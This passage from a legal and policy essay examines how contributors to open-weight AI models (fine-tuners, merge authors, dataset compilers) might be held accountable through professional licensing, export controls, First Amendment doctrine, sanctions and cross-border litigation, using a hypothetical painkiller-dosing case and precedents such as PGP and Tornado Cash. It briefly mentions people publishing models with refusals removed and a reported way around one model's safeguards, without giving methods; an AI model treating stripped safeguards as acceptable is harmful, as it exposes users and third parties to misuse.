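An entry exam would test skills that many contributors don't use. Ten of the nineteen hobbyists whom Kang and colleagues interviewed built their models in a visual tool, by connecting boxes on a screen instead of writing code. Merging two models on Civitai takes less skill than that, and compiling a dataset may take only patience and some knowledge of the subject. A register would be more useful because it would record contributors' names, which hub accounts usually lack, but it would cover only the people who signed up.

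It would be hard to decide which activity to reserve for licence-holders. Under Sharma's approach, the two freelancers in the study who built models for paying clients would probably need a licence, and the hair designer who makes models of Afro hairstyles as a hobby would not. Extending the rule to free uploads would also cover the Brazilian fine-tuner and the merge author. The Polish contributor would be harder to include. Sharma leaves the board to decide whether compiling training data counts as AI engineering, and a law that let only licence-holders publish a list of questions and answers would be uncomfortably close to licensing authors.

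Choi's three conditions don't fit contributors well either. He regards much of the work on datasets as tedious but routine, and notes that anyone who retrains an existing model inherits many of its first developer's choices. People who merge models exercise more judgement, since they pick the models and the proportions largely by trial and error, but it would be hard to persuade a court that society can't do without amateur merges. Choi suggests that a malpractice regime might need an exception for casual hobbyists and academic researchers, but he sees an urgent case for covering people who write general code libraries, because other developers build so much on them. A popular merge that hundreds of people reuse is arguably closer to a code library than to a private experiment.

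Even if a court applied a malpractice standard, victims might not gain. Suppose the patient's lawyers show that the Brazilian fine-tuner could have checked fifty doses in an evening. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could easily decide that skipping the check was careless. Under a malpractice standard based on custom, the lawyers would need an expert to testify that competent fine-tuners check their data. If most of them don't, the fine-tuner wins. The customary standard also allows for minority schools of thought that responsible experts support. People who publish models with the safeguards removed might claim to be such a school, although they would struggle to find experts to support them.

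Victims would also gain because American malpractice claims can cover purely financial losses and a professional can't escape them with a disclaimer. If a court treated a merge author as a professional, the author would lose much of the protection of an "as is" clause but gain the right to be judged by the standards of other merge authors.

Striking someone off a professional register is the weakest element of professional standards for people who fine-tune models, merge them or supply data. A doctor who loses a licence loses an income and usually the benefit of years of training. A hobbyist who lost one could go back to making models without it, unless the law restricted the activity to licence holders and someone enforced the restriction.

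### What nineteen hobbyists thought they owed other people

If no board sets contributors' standards, they must get them from somewhere else, and Kang and colleagues conducted interviews to find out where. They recruited mainly through hubs and social media and asked participants to pass the invitation on. Each participant received $35 for an interview of 75 to 90 minutes. Participants described how they worked and read a set of rules modelled on Civitai's. They also commented on two tools that a hub might offer, a form for disclosing where a model came from and a marker on each generated image that links it to the model.

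All nineteen recognised that models that make sexual images of children, or realistic pictures of identifiable people, do harm after release. Twelve wanted hubs to take firm action and accepted that model makers share the responsibility. They tended to think that a model maker's responsibility ends at release. A freelancer who makes realistic portraits felt responsible for building a model safely, with suitable data and clear documentation, but thought "users should be responsible how they use it".

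The physiotherapist and one other hobbyist wanted hubs to demand more. They worried about obviously illegal material, but also about models that misrepresent whole groups of people, and mentioned the many anime datasets that exaggerate women's bodies. Several others wanted clearer instructions, such as examples of acceptable training images. A designer who makes football memes said that without such guidance, people treat safety work as optional and time-consuming. Many of these hobbyists seem to have wanted something like a professional standard, or at least its written rules.

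They were less interested in the record-keeping that goes with it. Eight participants valued the disclosure form mainly as a way to control how their work was used and to protect themselves if someone misused it. One had discovered that people were using his model to make pornography without his consent. Others liked the image marker because it worked as a logo and would bring them a bigger audience. Kang and colleagues suspect that some creators will exaggerate or leave out information about the models and data they used, so that they can claim credit and avoid blame. Doctors can also falsify their notes, but a medical board can demand to see the notes and punish a doctor who did so.

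Seventeen of the nineteen participants relied heavily on a community of other model makers, usually on Discord. Members suggested base models, spotted errors and tested early versions. Before promoting his model more widely, the hair designer asked his group whether the model's pictures, such as those of Muslim women's hairstyles, were religiously appropriate. Four participants said they put the group's rules ahead of the hubs' guidelines, which they found hard to apply to their own work. The groups could also remove someone for copying another member's model, and one participant called being flagged "a big step that nobody is ready to take".

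Those rules mostly protected the members, though, by requiring people to give credit and not steal ideas. One participant said his community did not strictly enforce the hubs' bans on harmful models unless the models harmed someone in the group. That approach would not protect someone like the patient in the painkiller case.

The study covers only people in the United States who made image models, so none of them had to worry about a model giving someone the wrong drug dose. Only three participants were women. Recruiting through Discord and word of mouth probably made the study overstate how much model makers depend on communities, because people who work alone were less likely to hear about it. The interviews record what participants said about their groups' rules, so they can't show whether those rules prevented any harm.

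### An older project with a rule against abuse

A community's rules can protect people outside it. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed developers of a free tool for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body. Most deepfakes online at the time were pornographic videos of women who had not consented. Widder said in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) that the developers refused to help anyone making such videos and banned them from the project's chat rooms and forums, but admitted that these people could keep using the software.

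The developers did not think they could go further, because their licence let anyone use the tool for any purpose, as open-source licences must. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". Coraline Ada Ehmke, a developer who wrote a widely used code of conduct for open-source projects, sorts the developers' reasons for disclaiming responsibility into four arguments: that software should be free for any use, that nobody can control what is open, that a tool is as neutral as a hammer, and that somebody else would have built it anyway.

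In the Open Source Initiative interview *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, Widder distinguished harm caused by how developers build a system from harm caused by how people use it. Open projects are good at finding the first kind, since outsiders can inspect the code and report faults, but they make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the second. The wrong doses in the painkiller case are a fault in the data, which a community of careful fine-tuners might have caught. People who remove a model's refusals usually do so deliberately, and inspecting the model only confirms that the removal worked.

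### Licences, jobs and codes that contributors already have

Some contributors are licensed in another field, as the physiotherapist almost certainly is, but their regulators would rarely have grounds to discipline them over an image model. Three other participants were engineers, and most engineers in the United States can work for a company without a licence.

The connection has to be closer for a regulator to act. Some regulators discipline members for conduct outside work if it endangers patients or damages trust in the profession, and British tribunals have suspended doctors for spreading false claims about Covid-19 online. If the Polish contributor were a pharmacist and had said so on the dataset's page, a complaint about the wrong doses would be plausible. The regulator would know the contributor's name and address, could impose a serious penalty, and wouldn't need to prove that the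 dataset had put anyone in hospital. This route works best against the contributors who are most open about their expertise, because a pharmacist could avoid it by posting under a username.

Employers can reach more people than regulators can. A software company might require staff to get approval before publishing models, or dismiss an engineer who posted one with its safeguards removed. But the employer has to find out about the release first, and some places limit what it can do. Colorado, for example, generally bars firms from firing people for lawful activities in their own time.

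Anyone can adopt a voluntary code. The best known in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which has more than 100,000 members. Its 2018 version asks members to avoid harm and to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. The ACM can expel members, but few would lose their jobs as a result, and it can't expel a hobbyist who has never joined. Choi describes the take-up as disappointing and cites a 2018 experiment that gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Participants told to consider the ACM code made much the same choices as those who weren't. The experiment tested a reminder with no penalty attached, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a code that courts or employers enforce.

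Choi thinks a better code could still matter in court, as evidence of what competent developers do. He wants the ACM to publish decisions about real systems and answer practical questions, including what safeguards open-source contributions need. It would be easy to write a rule that anyone who publishes a medical dataset should check the doses against a reference book. But the rule would help the patient only if enough contributors followed it to make it a custom, or if a judge in an ordinary negligence case treated it as evidence of what reasonable people do.

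### Would licensing catch the right people?

Critics of occupational licensing argue that it keeps people out of a trade and raises prices without improving quality. Sharma partly agrees, and would guard against this by giving practising engineers no more than half the seats on the board. Like any heavy duty on contributors, a compulsory licence for publishing models might drive volunteers away while pseudonymous uploaders ignored it. It could also push other hobbyists into private Discord groups, where outsiders can't inspect what they make.

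An American licence would not bind the Brazilian fine-tuner or engineers in China. Enforcing a licence against people who upload under pseudonyms would require checking every uploader's identity. A government that could do that would already have solved the hardest part of holding individuals accountable, without needing to create a profession.

Supporters of professional standards can reply that a standard of care doesn't require restricting who can do the work. Choi presents the malpractice rule as a way to keep the software field open to anyone while allowing some legal scrutiny. A court can apply a standard to anyone a claimant can find, and an employer can write one into a contract. This answers the complaint about excluding amateurs, but it doesn't help with anonymous uploaders.

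Professional standards have more influence over the people who release models and the people who deploy them than over the contributors in between. Sharma suggests that if engineers collectively decided that releasing the weights of highly capable models was against the public interest, a company such as Meta could not force its licensed staff to do it, and contributors would have nothing to modify. A similar rule could apply to the German firm. If a licensed engineer had to approve the health assistant before it went on sale, that engineer would answer for the Polish data, the Brazilian fine-tuning and the merge as if they were their own work. Few engineers would risk a career on an anonymous merge they couldn't check. The merge author would lose a customer, a mild penalty that doesn't require anyone to identify them. The rule would not affect someone who downloads an uncensored model to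 use at home, because nobody has to approve that.

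## Export controls and the publication of code and weights

Unlike professional licensing, which binds only people who hold or need a licence, export control law covers anyone who sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, including a hobbyist who earns nothing from it. In the United States, deliberately breaking the main export rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. American officials have tried to use such rules against people who published software, and those cases are the best guide to what might happen to someone who publishes weights.

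### Encryption in the 1990s

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. A friend posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. US law then classed strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence from the State Department. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. A conviction could have meant ten years in prison.

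Zimmermann lived in the United States and had put his own name on the program, so investigators had no trouble finding him. But somebody else had uploaded it, and nobody knew whether putting a file on the internet counted as exporting it. PGP kept spreading during the investigation. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining why, so no court answered the export question.

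US export rules treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department let anyone export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the code for several ciphers, but required a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code. MIT Press then published PGP's code as a book, and supporters in Europe later scanned a printed version and rebuilt the working program from it.

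Two other Americans went to court themselves. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the State Department refused Bernstein permission to share his academic paper or his source code, the human-readable text of the program. He argued that the government was making him ask permission to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids.

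A federal appeals court agreed with him in 1999. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, but the court thought people write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run. The court also objected to the licensing process, which set no firm deadline for a decision and gave applicants no quick way to have a judge review it.

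The judgment has no legal force because the court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then let Bernstein post his work before the larger panel could rule. Other judges have still used the opinion's reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export the printed textbook chapter but not the electronic programs. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to share ideas about programming. Because the government had just relaxed the export rules, the court sent the case back to the lower court without striking them down. Since 2000 Americans have been able to post encryption source code without a licence. At first they had to notify the government by email, but since 2021 they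 have had to do so only for non-standard encryption methods.

In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding the hacker magazine editor Eric Corley to post it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Anyone who relies on these cases to defend a model would also have to overcome that judgment.

### The exclusion for published material

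Most contributors will never need a constitutional argument, because current export rules exclude published material. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, cover most civilian goods and technology with military uses. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the regulations, once someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a website anyone can visit is enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exclusion with the free exchange of information that the First Amendment protects.

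Because of the exclusion, sharing a model privately can carry more legal risk than publishing it. An American who emails a merge to one person at a Russian arms manufacturer could be committing a serious offence. If the same American posts the merge on Hugging Face, where anyone can download it, including the manufacturer, the export regulations no longer cover the file. Many hobbyists share their models in private Discord groups, and a file that only approved members can download may not count as published.

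The government can narrow the exclusion. In 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days before the State Department wrote to him that he might have exported weapons data without a licence. He took the files down, but copies stayed up elsewhere. He sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to lift the restriction while the case went on, although one judge dissented on free-speech grounds. When the Commerce Department took over responsibility for such files in 2020, it amended the rules so that they still cover a ready-to-print gun file after it is posted online.

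The rule on gun files is the closest precedent for a rule against publishing certain weights. A government could deny the exclusion for published material to a narrow class of models, such as those trained to design pathogens. But a gun file is much easier to define, because an official can open it and see what it makes, while finding out what a model can do takes testing.

### Whether weights are speech

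If the government narrowed the exclusion for weights, an American contributor's main defence would be the First Amendment. A court would decide whether weights are speech and, if so, how closely to examine the restriction. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and it usually loses. Under the looser test that courts apply to conduct with some expressive content, it must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a rule no broader than necessary.

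Rozenshtein argues that weights generally fall outside the First Amendment:

1. Code counts as speech only when people use it to communicate with each other.
2. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something.
3. Even an expert cannot read a list of billions of numbers and learn what it means.
4. So publishing weights is usually conduct, and the government may regulate it as conduct.

He also answers the claim that anything that conveys information about itself must be speech. He quotes another legal scholar, Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, robbing a bank would be speech too, because it shows people how to rob a bank.

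Rozenshtein leaves room for exceptions. The government couldn't ban a video game merely because players can't read its machine code, and a rule that stopped people using a model might similarly infringe their rights. But most people use models that run on a company's servers, so he doubts that they need the weights. This argument is weaker for the hobbyist with the hanbok pictures, who needed the weights to make a model that drew hanbok properly.

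The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis separates the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from the weights, which are data. The weights represent text that people chose, and choosing and arranging other people's words is itself protected expression, as the Supreme Court held of social media feeds in 2024. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read the raw numbers, because they can't read the pits on a CD either.

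The comparison with a CD is the weakest part of the argument. A CD player reproduces the recording that musicians made, while a model produces text that its maker never wrote and may not have foreseen. Paradis accepts that a model compresses far more loosely than a CD, but sees no rule in existing law that makes this decisive. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article about California's SB 1047, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield call the free-speech objection "quite weak". They stress that machines write the weights and that people have almost no influence over what the raw numbers might communicate.

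Paradis's reasoning suits some contributors better than others. The Polish contributor in the painkiller case published text that anyone can read, so a comparable American would have the strongest claim, whatever courts decide about weights. A fine-tuner who picks and labels every example can point to real editorial choices, while a merge author chooses only a few models and the proportions in which to combine them. Someone who edits weights to suppress refusals could argue that refusing is one viewpoint and removing refusals is another, but Corley made a similar appeal to expression and lost because of what his program did.

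The three contributors in that case would probably have no First Amendment rights to rely on. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting abroad have none. Americans, however, have a right to receive material from foreigners, so the challenge would more likely come from an American user or the hub.

Whether model weights are speech was still an open question in October 2026. Ben Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. In film censorship cases, courts have required that the official decide quickly, that the applicant be able to reach a judge soon afterwards, and that the government prove the restriction is justified. These protections would matter more to a hobbyist than to a company, because a company with lawyers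 can wait eight months for a licence, while a volunteer would probably give up.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not weights. They also class a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Their position supports Vagle's caution, since a government could be right that the First Amendment doesn't protect weights and still lose in court over how it restricted their release.

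### The control on closed weights

The United States once put AI weights on its export control list but never enforced the entry. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the entry, numbered 4E091, alongside new limits on chips. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and required a licence to send their weights to any country.

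The rule exempted open-weight models however much computation had gone into them, so it would never have stopped anyone from publishing weights. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each strong open release, including a Chinese one, would therefore have reduced the number of American models that needed a licence. That is sensible if the aim is to protect a lead, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls.

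The computing threshold alone would have excluded hobbyists. The fine-tuning run described earlier, with 8 billion weights and 10 million tokens, took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one 200-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it was unclear in that period which parts of the rule still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the entry on 19 November 2026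 and stated in its notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that the 2025 rule had "never been enforced".

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Five months before it formally removed the control on weights, the administration went further than its predecessor had. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered the flaw minor.

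The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers, but that this one was unusually broad, applying to every foreigner in the world.

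The letter took two new legal steps by treating a model as a controlled item and use of the model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access for years, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that power.

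*Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the most likely defence, that access might amount to handing over the technology because foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers. The essay argues that this is doubtful, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It accepts that access to the weights themselves probably is a release, so someone who sends unpublished weights to a foreigner is on weaker legal ground than a company that only answers a foreigner's prompts.

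The letter took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. It couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Around the end of the month it withdrew the controls altogether. According to DW, Anthropic had first agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, but the withdrawal probably left little for a judge to decide.

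A similar letter could not have recalled an open-weight model. The day after Anthropic's shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT Licence for anyone to download and run. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, regard the release as a response to the letter. Training a model takes longer than a day, so the company could at most have changed its launch date or marketing in response. But their broader point holds, because once people had copied GLM-5.2, neither Z.ai nor any government could switch it off.

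A letter to a contributor would achieve even less. If the merge author in the painkiller case turned out to live in Ohio, the Commerce Department might write to demand a licence for any further export of the merge. But the power it used against Anthropic applies to items "subject to" the export regulations, and a published merge is not subject to them. Even if the department first changed that rule, the merge author could only delete the merge's page, and the German firm would still have its copy.

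### Restricting Chinese models

In July 2026 the debate in Washington turned to imports of model weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes proposals to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, make American firms liable for hosting Chinese models, and use sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other signatories published a letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models. Some of them had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and Microsoft rents out computers that run them.

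The proposals would affect individuals differently. The Entity List names foreign companies and people to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. It restricts what goes to them, so adding Alibaba would not by itself stop an American from downloading Qwen. Liability for hosting would not apply to the downloader either, but hubs would probably remove the models, which could affect many contributors who had done nothing wrong. To remove every Qwen derivative, a hub would first have to find them all, and most model pages don't name a parent model.

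The policy scholar Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would instead subject Chinese models to the same mandatory safety tests as any others. Somebody would still have to decide whether a test result for Qwen covers other people's fine-tunes of it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that in 2026 they accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. A ban would now disrupt many more people than it would have two years ago. In November, John Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, still asked whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all.

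One American proposal would have punished individuals directly. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a cheap and capable open-weight model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's. It would have banned importing AI technology developed in China and exporting American AI technology there. Individual violators would have faced export-control penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Critics pointed out that someone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights at home might count as an importer. An American who posted a fine-tune for anyone to download might likewise have counted as exporting it to China.

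Congress has not passed the bill. If it had, investigators might have found downloaders through a hub's records, but a VPN or a copy on a foreign website would have defeated most attempts. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective" and that regulators should consider each model's risk when deciding how its developer may release it. The bill also had little to do with accountability for harm, since it would have imposed the same maximum sentence on a student who downloaded a model to summarise lecture notes as on someone who used it to write malware.

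### The Linux maintainers

Sanctions law, which is separate from export control, forbids dealings with particular people, companies or countries. Individual open-source contributors have already lost their positions because of it. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, depends on several thousand developers. Some are maintainers, who review other people's changes to one part of the code and whose names and email addresses are listed in a public file.

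In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior developers, deleted about a dozen entries from its MAINTAINERS file, nearly all of them for Russians. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said that those removed could return if they provided enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision and said he would not reverse it. Another senior developer later passed on the lawyers' advice that people could not be maintainers if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list, or was owned or controlled by a company on it.

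The removal of the Russian maintainers was quick because nobody had to win a case against them. People and organisations in the United States risked penalties under American law for working with them, and complied. The project already knew who the maintainers were and, in several cases, could tell where they worked from their email addresses. Nobody accused any of them of writing harmful code, and their code stayed in the kernel.

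The maintainers lost their roles because of an actual or presumed employer, and each had to prove otherwise to return, so the episode is a poor model for holding people responsible. It does show that sanctions can remove a named person from a project that needs to know who its members are. Model hubs have much less information about their uploaders. Hugging Face could not tell from a username whether a sanctioned Russian firm employed the merge author in the painkiller case.

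### Before and after an upload

Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The November 2026 rule targets one such point, the computing power needed to train a powerful base model. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That limit could restrict a Chinese upstream developer but would not affect a fine-tuner who rents one chip for an evening.

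A contributor can still break the law before publishing anything. With 4E091 gone, the control list has no entry specifically for AI weights, but unpublished weights sent from the United States generally remain subject to the basic export rules. An American who emails a private fine-tune to someone in Iran or to a company on a US restricted-party list may need a licence, whatever the size of the model. The same applies if the sender knows the recipient wants it for a chemical or biological weapons programme. Prosecutors would have to prove that the sender acted wilfully, but the government can impose civil fines of several hundred thousand dollars without such proof.

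Hobbyists could easily miss the sanctions risk in paid commissions. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but generally only if they already exist. A fine-tuner who sells a finished model to anyone who asks might fit the exemption, but it would be much harder to claim for one who builds a model to order for a client on the sanctions list, because that is providing a service. A freelancer who knows a client only by a Discord username cannot check whether the client is on the list.

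The export regulations mostly stop applying to a model once it is published. To act against an upload under those rules, the government would first have to amend the exclusion for published material, as it did for gun files. Even then, it could not prosecute someone for having posted a model before the amendment, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It could demand that the contributor take the model down, and it might treat leaving the file online as a new offence, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

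A narrower exclusion would in practice fall mostly on hubs. The Brazilian fine-tuner uploaded a model derived from a Chinese one to an American hub, and when a German firm downloaded it, the hub's servers sent the file out of the United States. An American official could tell the hub to stop distributing the file without knowing who the fine-tuner was, but the fine-tuner could upload it to a site in another country the same day.

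## Prosecutions and lawsuits against individual developers across borders

An American official can tell a hub to stop distributing the Brazilian fine-tuner's model, but American, Irish and German authorities need Brazil's help to hold the fine-tuner accountable. Courts and police have well-established procedures for getting that help. In the past few years, prosecutors and companies have brought cases against several software developers, with or without those procedures. Those cases are the best guide to what a contributor living abroad might face.

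### Reaching someone in another country

A court first needs jurisdiction, the authority to decide a case against a particular person over particular conduct. Courts often accept a claim if the injury happened in their country, even if the careless act happened elsewhere. An Irish court could therefore probably hear the patient's claim against the fine-tuner, although the lawyers would need a judge's permission to start it because Brazil is outside the EU. American courts are stricter with foreign defendants and generally want evidence that the defendant deliberately directed some activity at the state or country where the claimant is suing.

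The claimant then has to serve the claim, which means delivering it in a way the law recognises. Ireland and Brazil both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty under which a government office in each country passes on legal papers from the others. The patient's lawyers would send the claim, translated into Portuguese, to the Brazilian office. Brazil has objected to service by post under the treaty, so posting the claim directly to the defendant could make the eventual judgment unenforceable there.

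If the fine-tuner ignored the papers, the Irish court could give judgment by default, without hearing the other side. To collect any money, the patient would have to ask Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to recognise the judgment. That court would check that the fine-tuner had been properly served and that the judgment was consistent with Brazilian public policy, but it would not retry the case. The patient could avoid most of this by suing in Brazil, but would have to hire a Brazilian lawyer and fight the case in Portuguese.

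The treaty does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, as the merge author's is. American judges sometimes allow service online instead. In Justia's *Microsoft Corp. et al v. John Does 1-39*, a 2012 ruling about networks of hijacked computers, Microsoft and its co-plaintiffs had served unknown defendants by email and by publishing the papers on the internet. Some defendants replied without revealing who they were. In June 2026 a federal court in Florida let Microsoft do something similar. According to the notice in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the five unnamed people it addresses are served when they read it.

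Prosecutors seek evidence abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which their government asks another to collect it, for example by searching a home or obtaining a hub's login records. A 2013 review for President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, by which time an internet provider may have deleted the records. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Brazil has joined, lets police ask for data to be kept while the formal request goes through.

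The country also needs custody of the suspect to try them, usually through extradition. Most treaties allow extradition only if the act is a crime in both countries, a rule known as dual criminality. This rule protected Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, in 2000. Investigators there suspected him of releasing the ILOVEYOU virus, which infected millions of computers worldwide. The Philippines had no law against hacking at the time, so prosecutors there dropped the case and the United States could not extradite him. The Philippines passed a law within weeks, but it did not apply to his earlier conduct.

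The Brazilian fine-tuner would be even safer. Irish law generally treats causing a non-fatal injury as a crime only if it was intentional or reckless, so an Irish prosecutor probably couldn't bring a charge over a few unchecked doses. Brazilian law punishes negligent injury, but lightly. Brazil's constitution also forbids extraditing citizens born there, whatever the charge. If the fine-tuner did something much worse, they could realistically only be tried in Brazil or arrested while travelling abroad. The Polish contributor has less protection, because EU countries use a faster arrest warrant that drops the dual criminality test for 32 categories of serious crime.

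### The Tornado Cash developers

Tornado Cash is a tool for making cryptocurrency payments private. It runs on Ethereum, a public ledger where anyone can trace money between addresses. A user deposits a fixed sum into a pool that holds other people's deposits, and later withdraws the same sum to a new address. A cryptographic proof confirms that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The core programs, called smart contracts, run automatically, and in 2020 the founders gave up the power to change them.

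The three founders lived in different places, and their cases have differed as a result. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living in Amstelveen, near Amsterdam, in August 2022. American agents arrested Roman Storm in Washington State a year later. Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen, faces the same American charges as Storm but was still at large when Storm's trial ended.

In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the Dutch judiciary's own account, the court traced 1.2 billion dollars in the tool to 36 thefts and thought the true figure was higher. Pertsev said that he had wanted to give people privacy, that users were responsible for not abusing the tool, and that its design made it impossible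 for him to stop them. The court's answer had four steps:

1. Tornado Cash hides where money came from, and hiding the origin of stolen money is laundering.
2. The tool works exactly as its founders designed it, so they are responsible for what it does.
3. They could have built in a way to act against abuse, and chose not to.
4. Pertsev knew that criminals used it, because he was in chat groups that discussed the thefts, and he went on improving it until his arrest.

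The third step matters most for people who publish model weights, because they cannot take them back either. heise's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes the judgment as calling the unchangeable code "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers". The founders had handed the project's governance to its community of users, but the court held that this made no difference. One judge said from the bench that the tool was by nature "intended for criminals", according to Axios' *Tornado Cash developer convicted in The Netherlands* (2024). The court also confiscated Pertsev's Porsche and about 1.9 million euros in cryptocurrency.

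Judith de Boer, a Dutch lawyer who now runs Pertsev's appeal, criticised the judgment two days after it came out, in Hertoghs Advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024). She argued that only people can commit crimes, and that a tool does nothing until someone deposits money in it. Co-perpetrators must consciously work together, she wrote, and Pertsev had no contact with the thieves. She also thought the court had overlooked timing. Knowing that criminals use mixers did not mean he knew about the particular transactions in the charge, and it was unclear what he could have done about them once the contracts could not be changed.

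The timing argument looks stronger than the argument that tools are neutral. It is odd to convict someone of laundering a particular sum if he learned of it afterwards and could not have stopped it. The neutrality argument is weaker against Pertsev because the court relied heavily on what he did after he knew of the laundering. A contributor who posts a model once and moves on has no such record, but one who reads complaints in the comments about fraud and then uploads an improved version would look more like Pertsev.

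The Dutch court's reasoning is harder to apply to models, though, because Tornado Cash performed the whole act of concealment by itself. A model with its safeguards removed can write a convincing phishing email, but a person still has to send it and collect the money.

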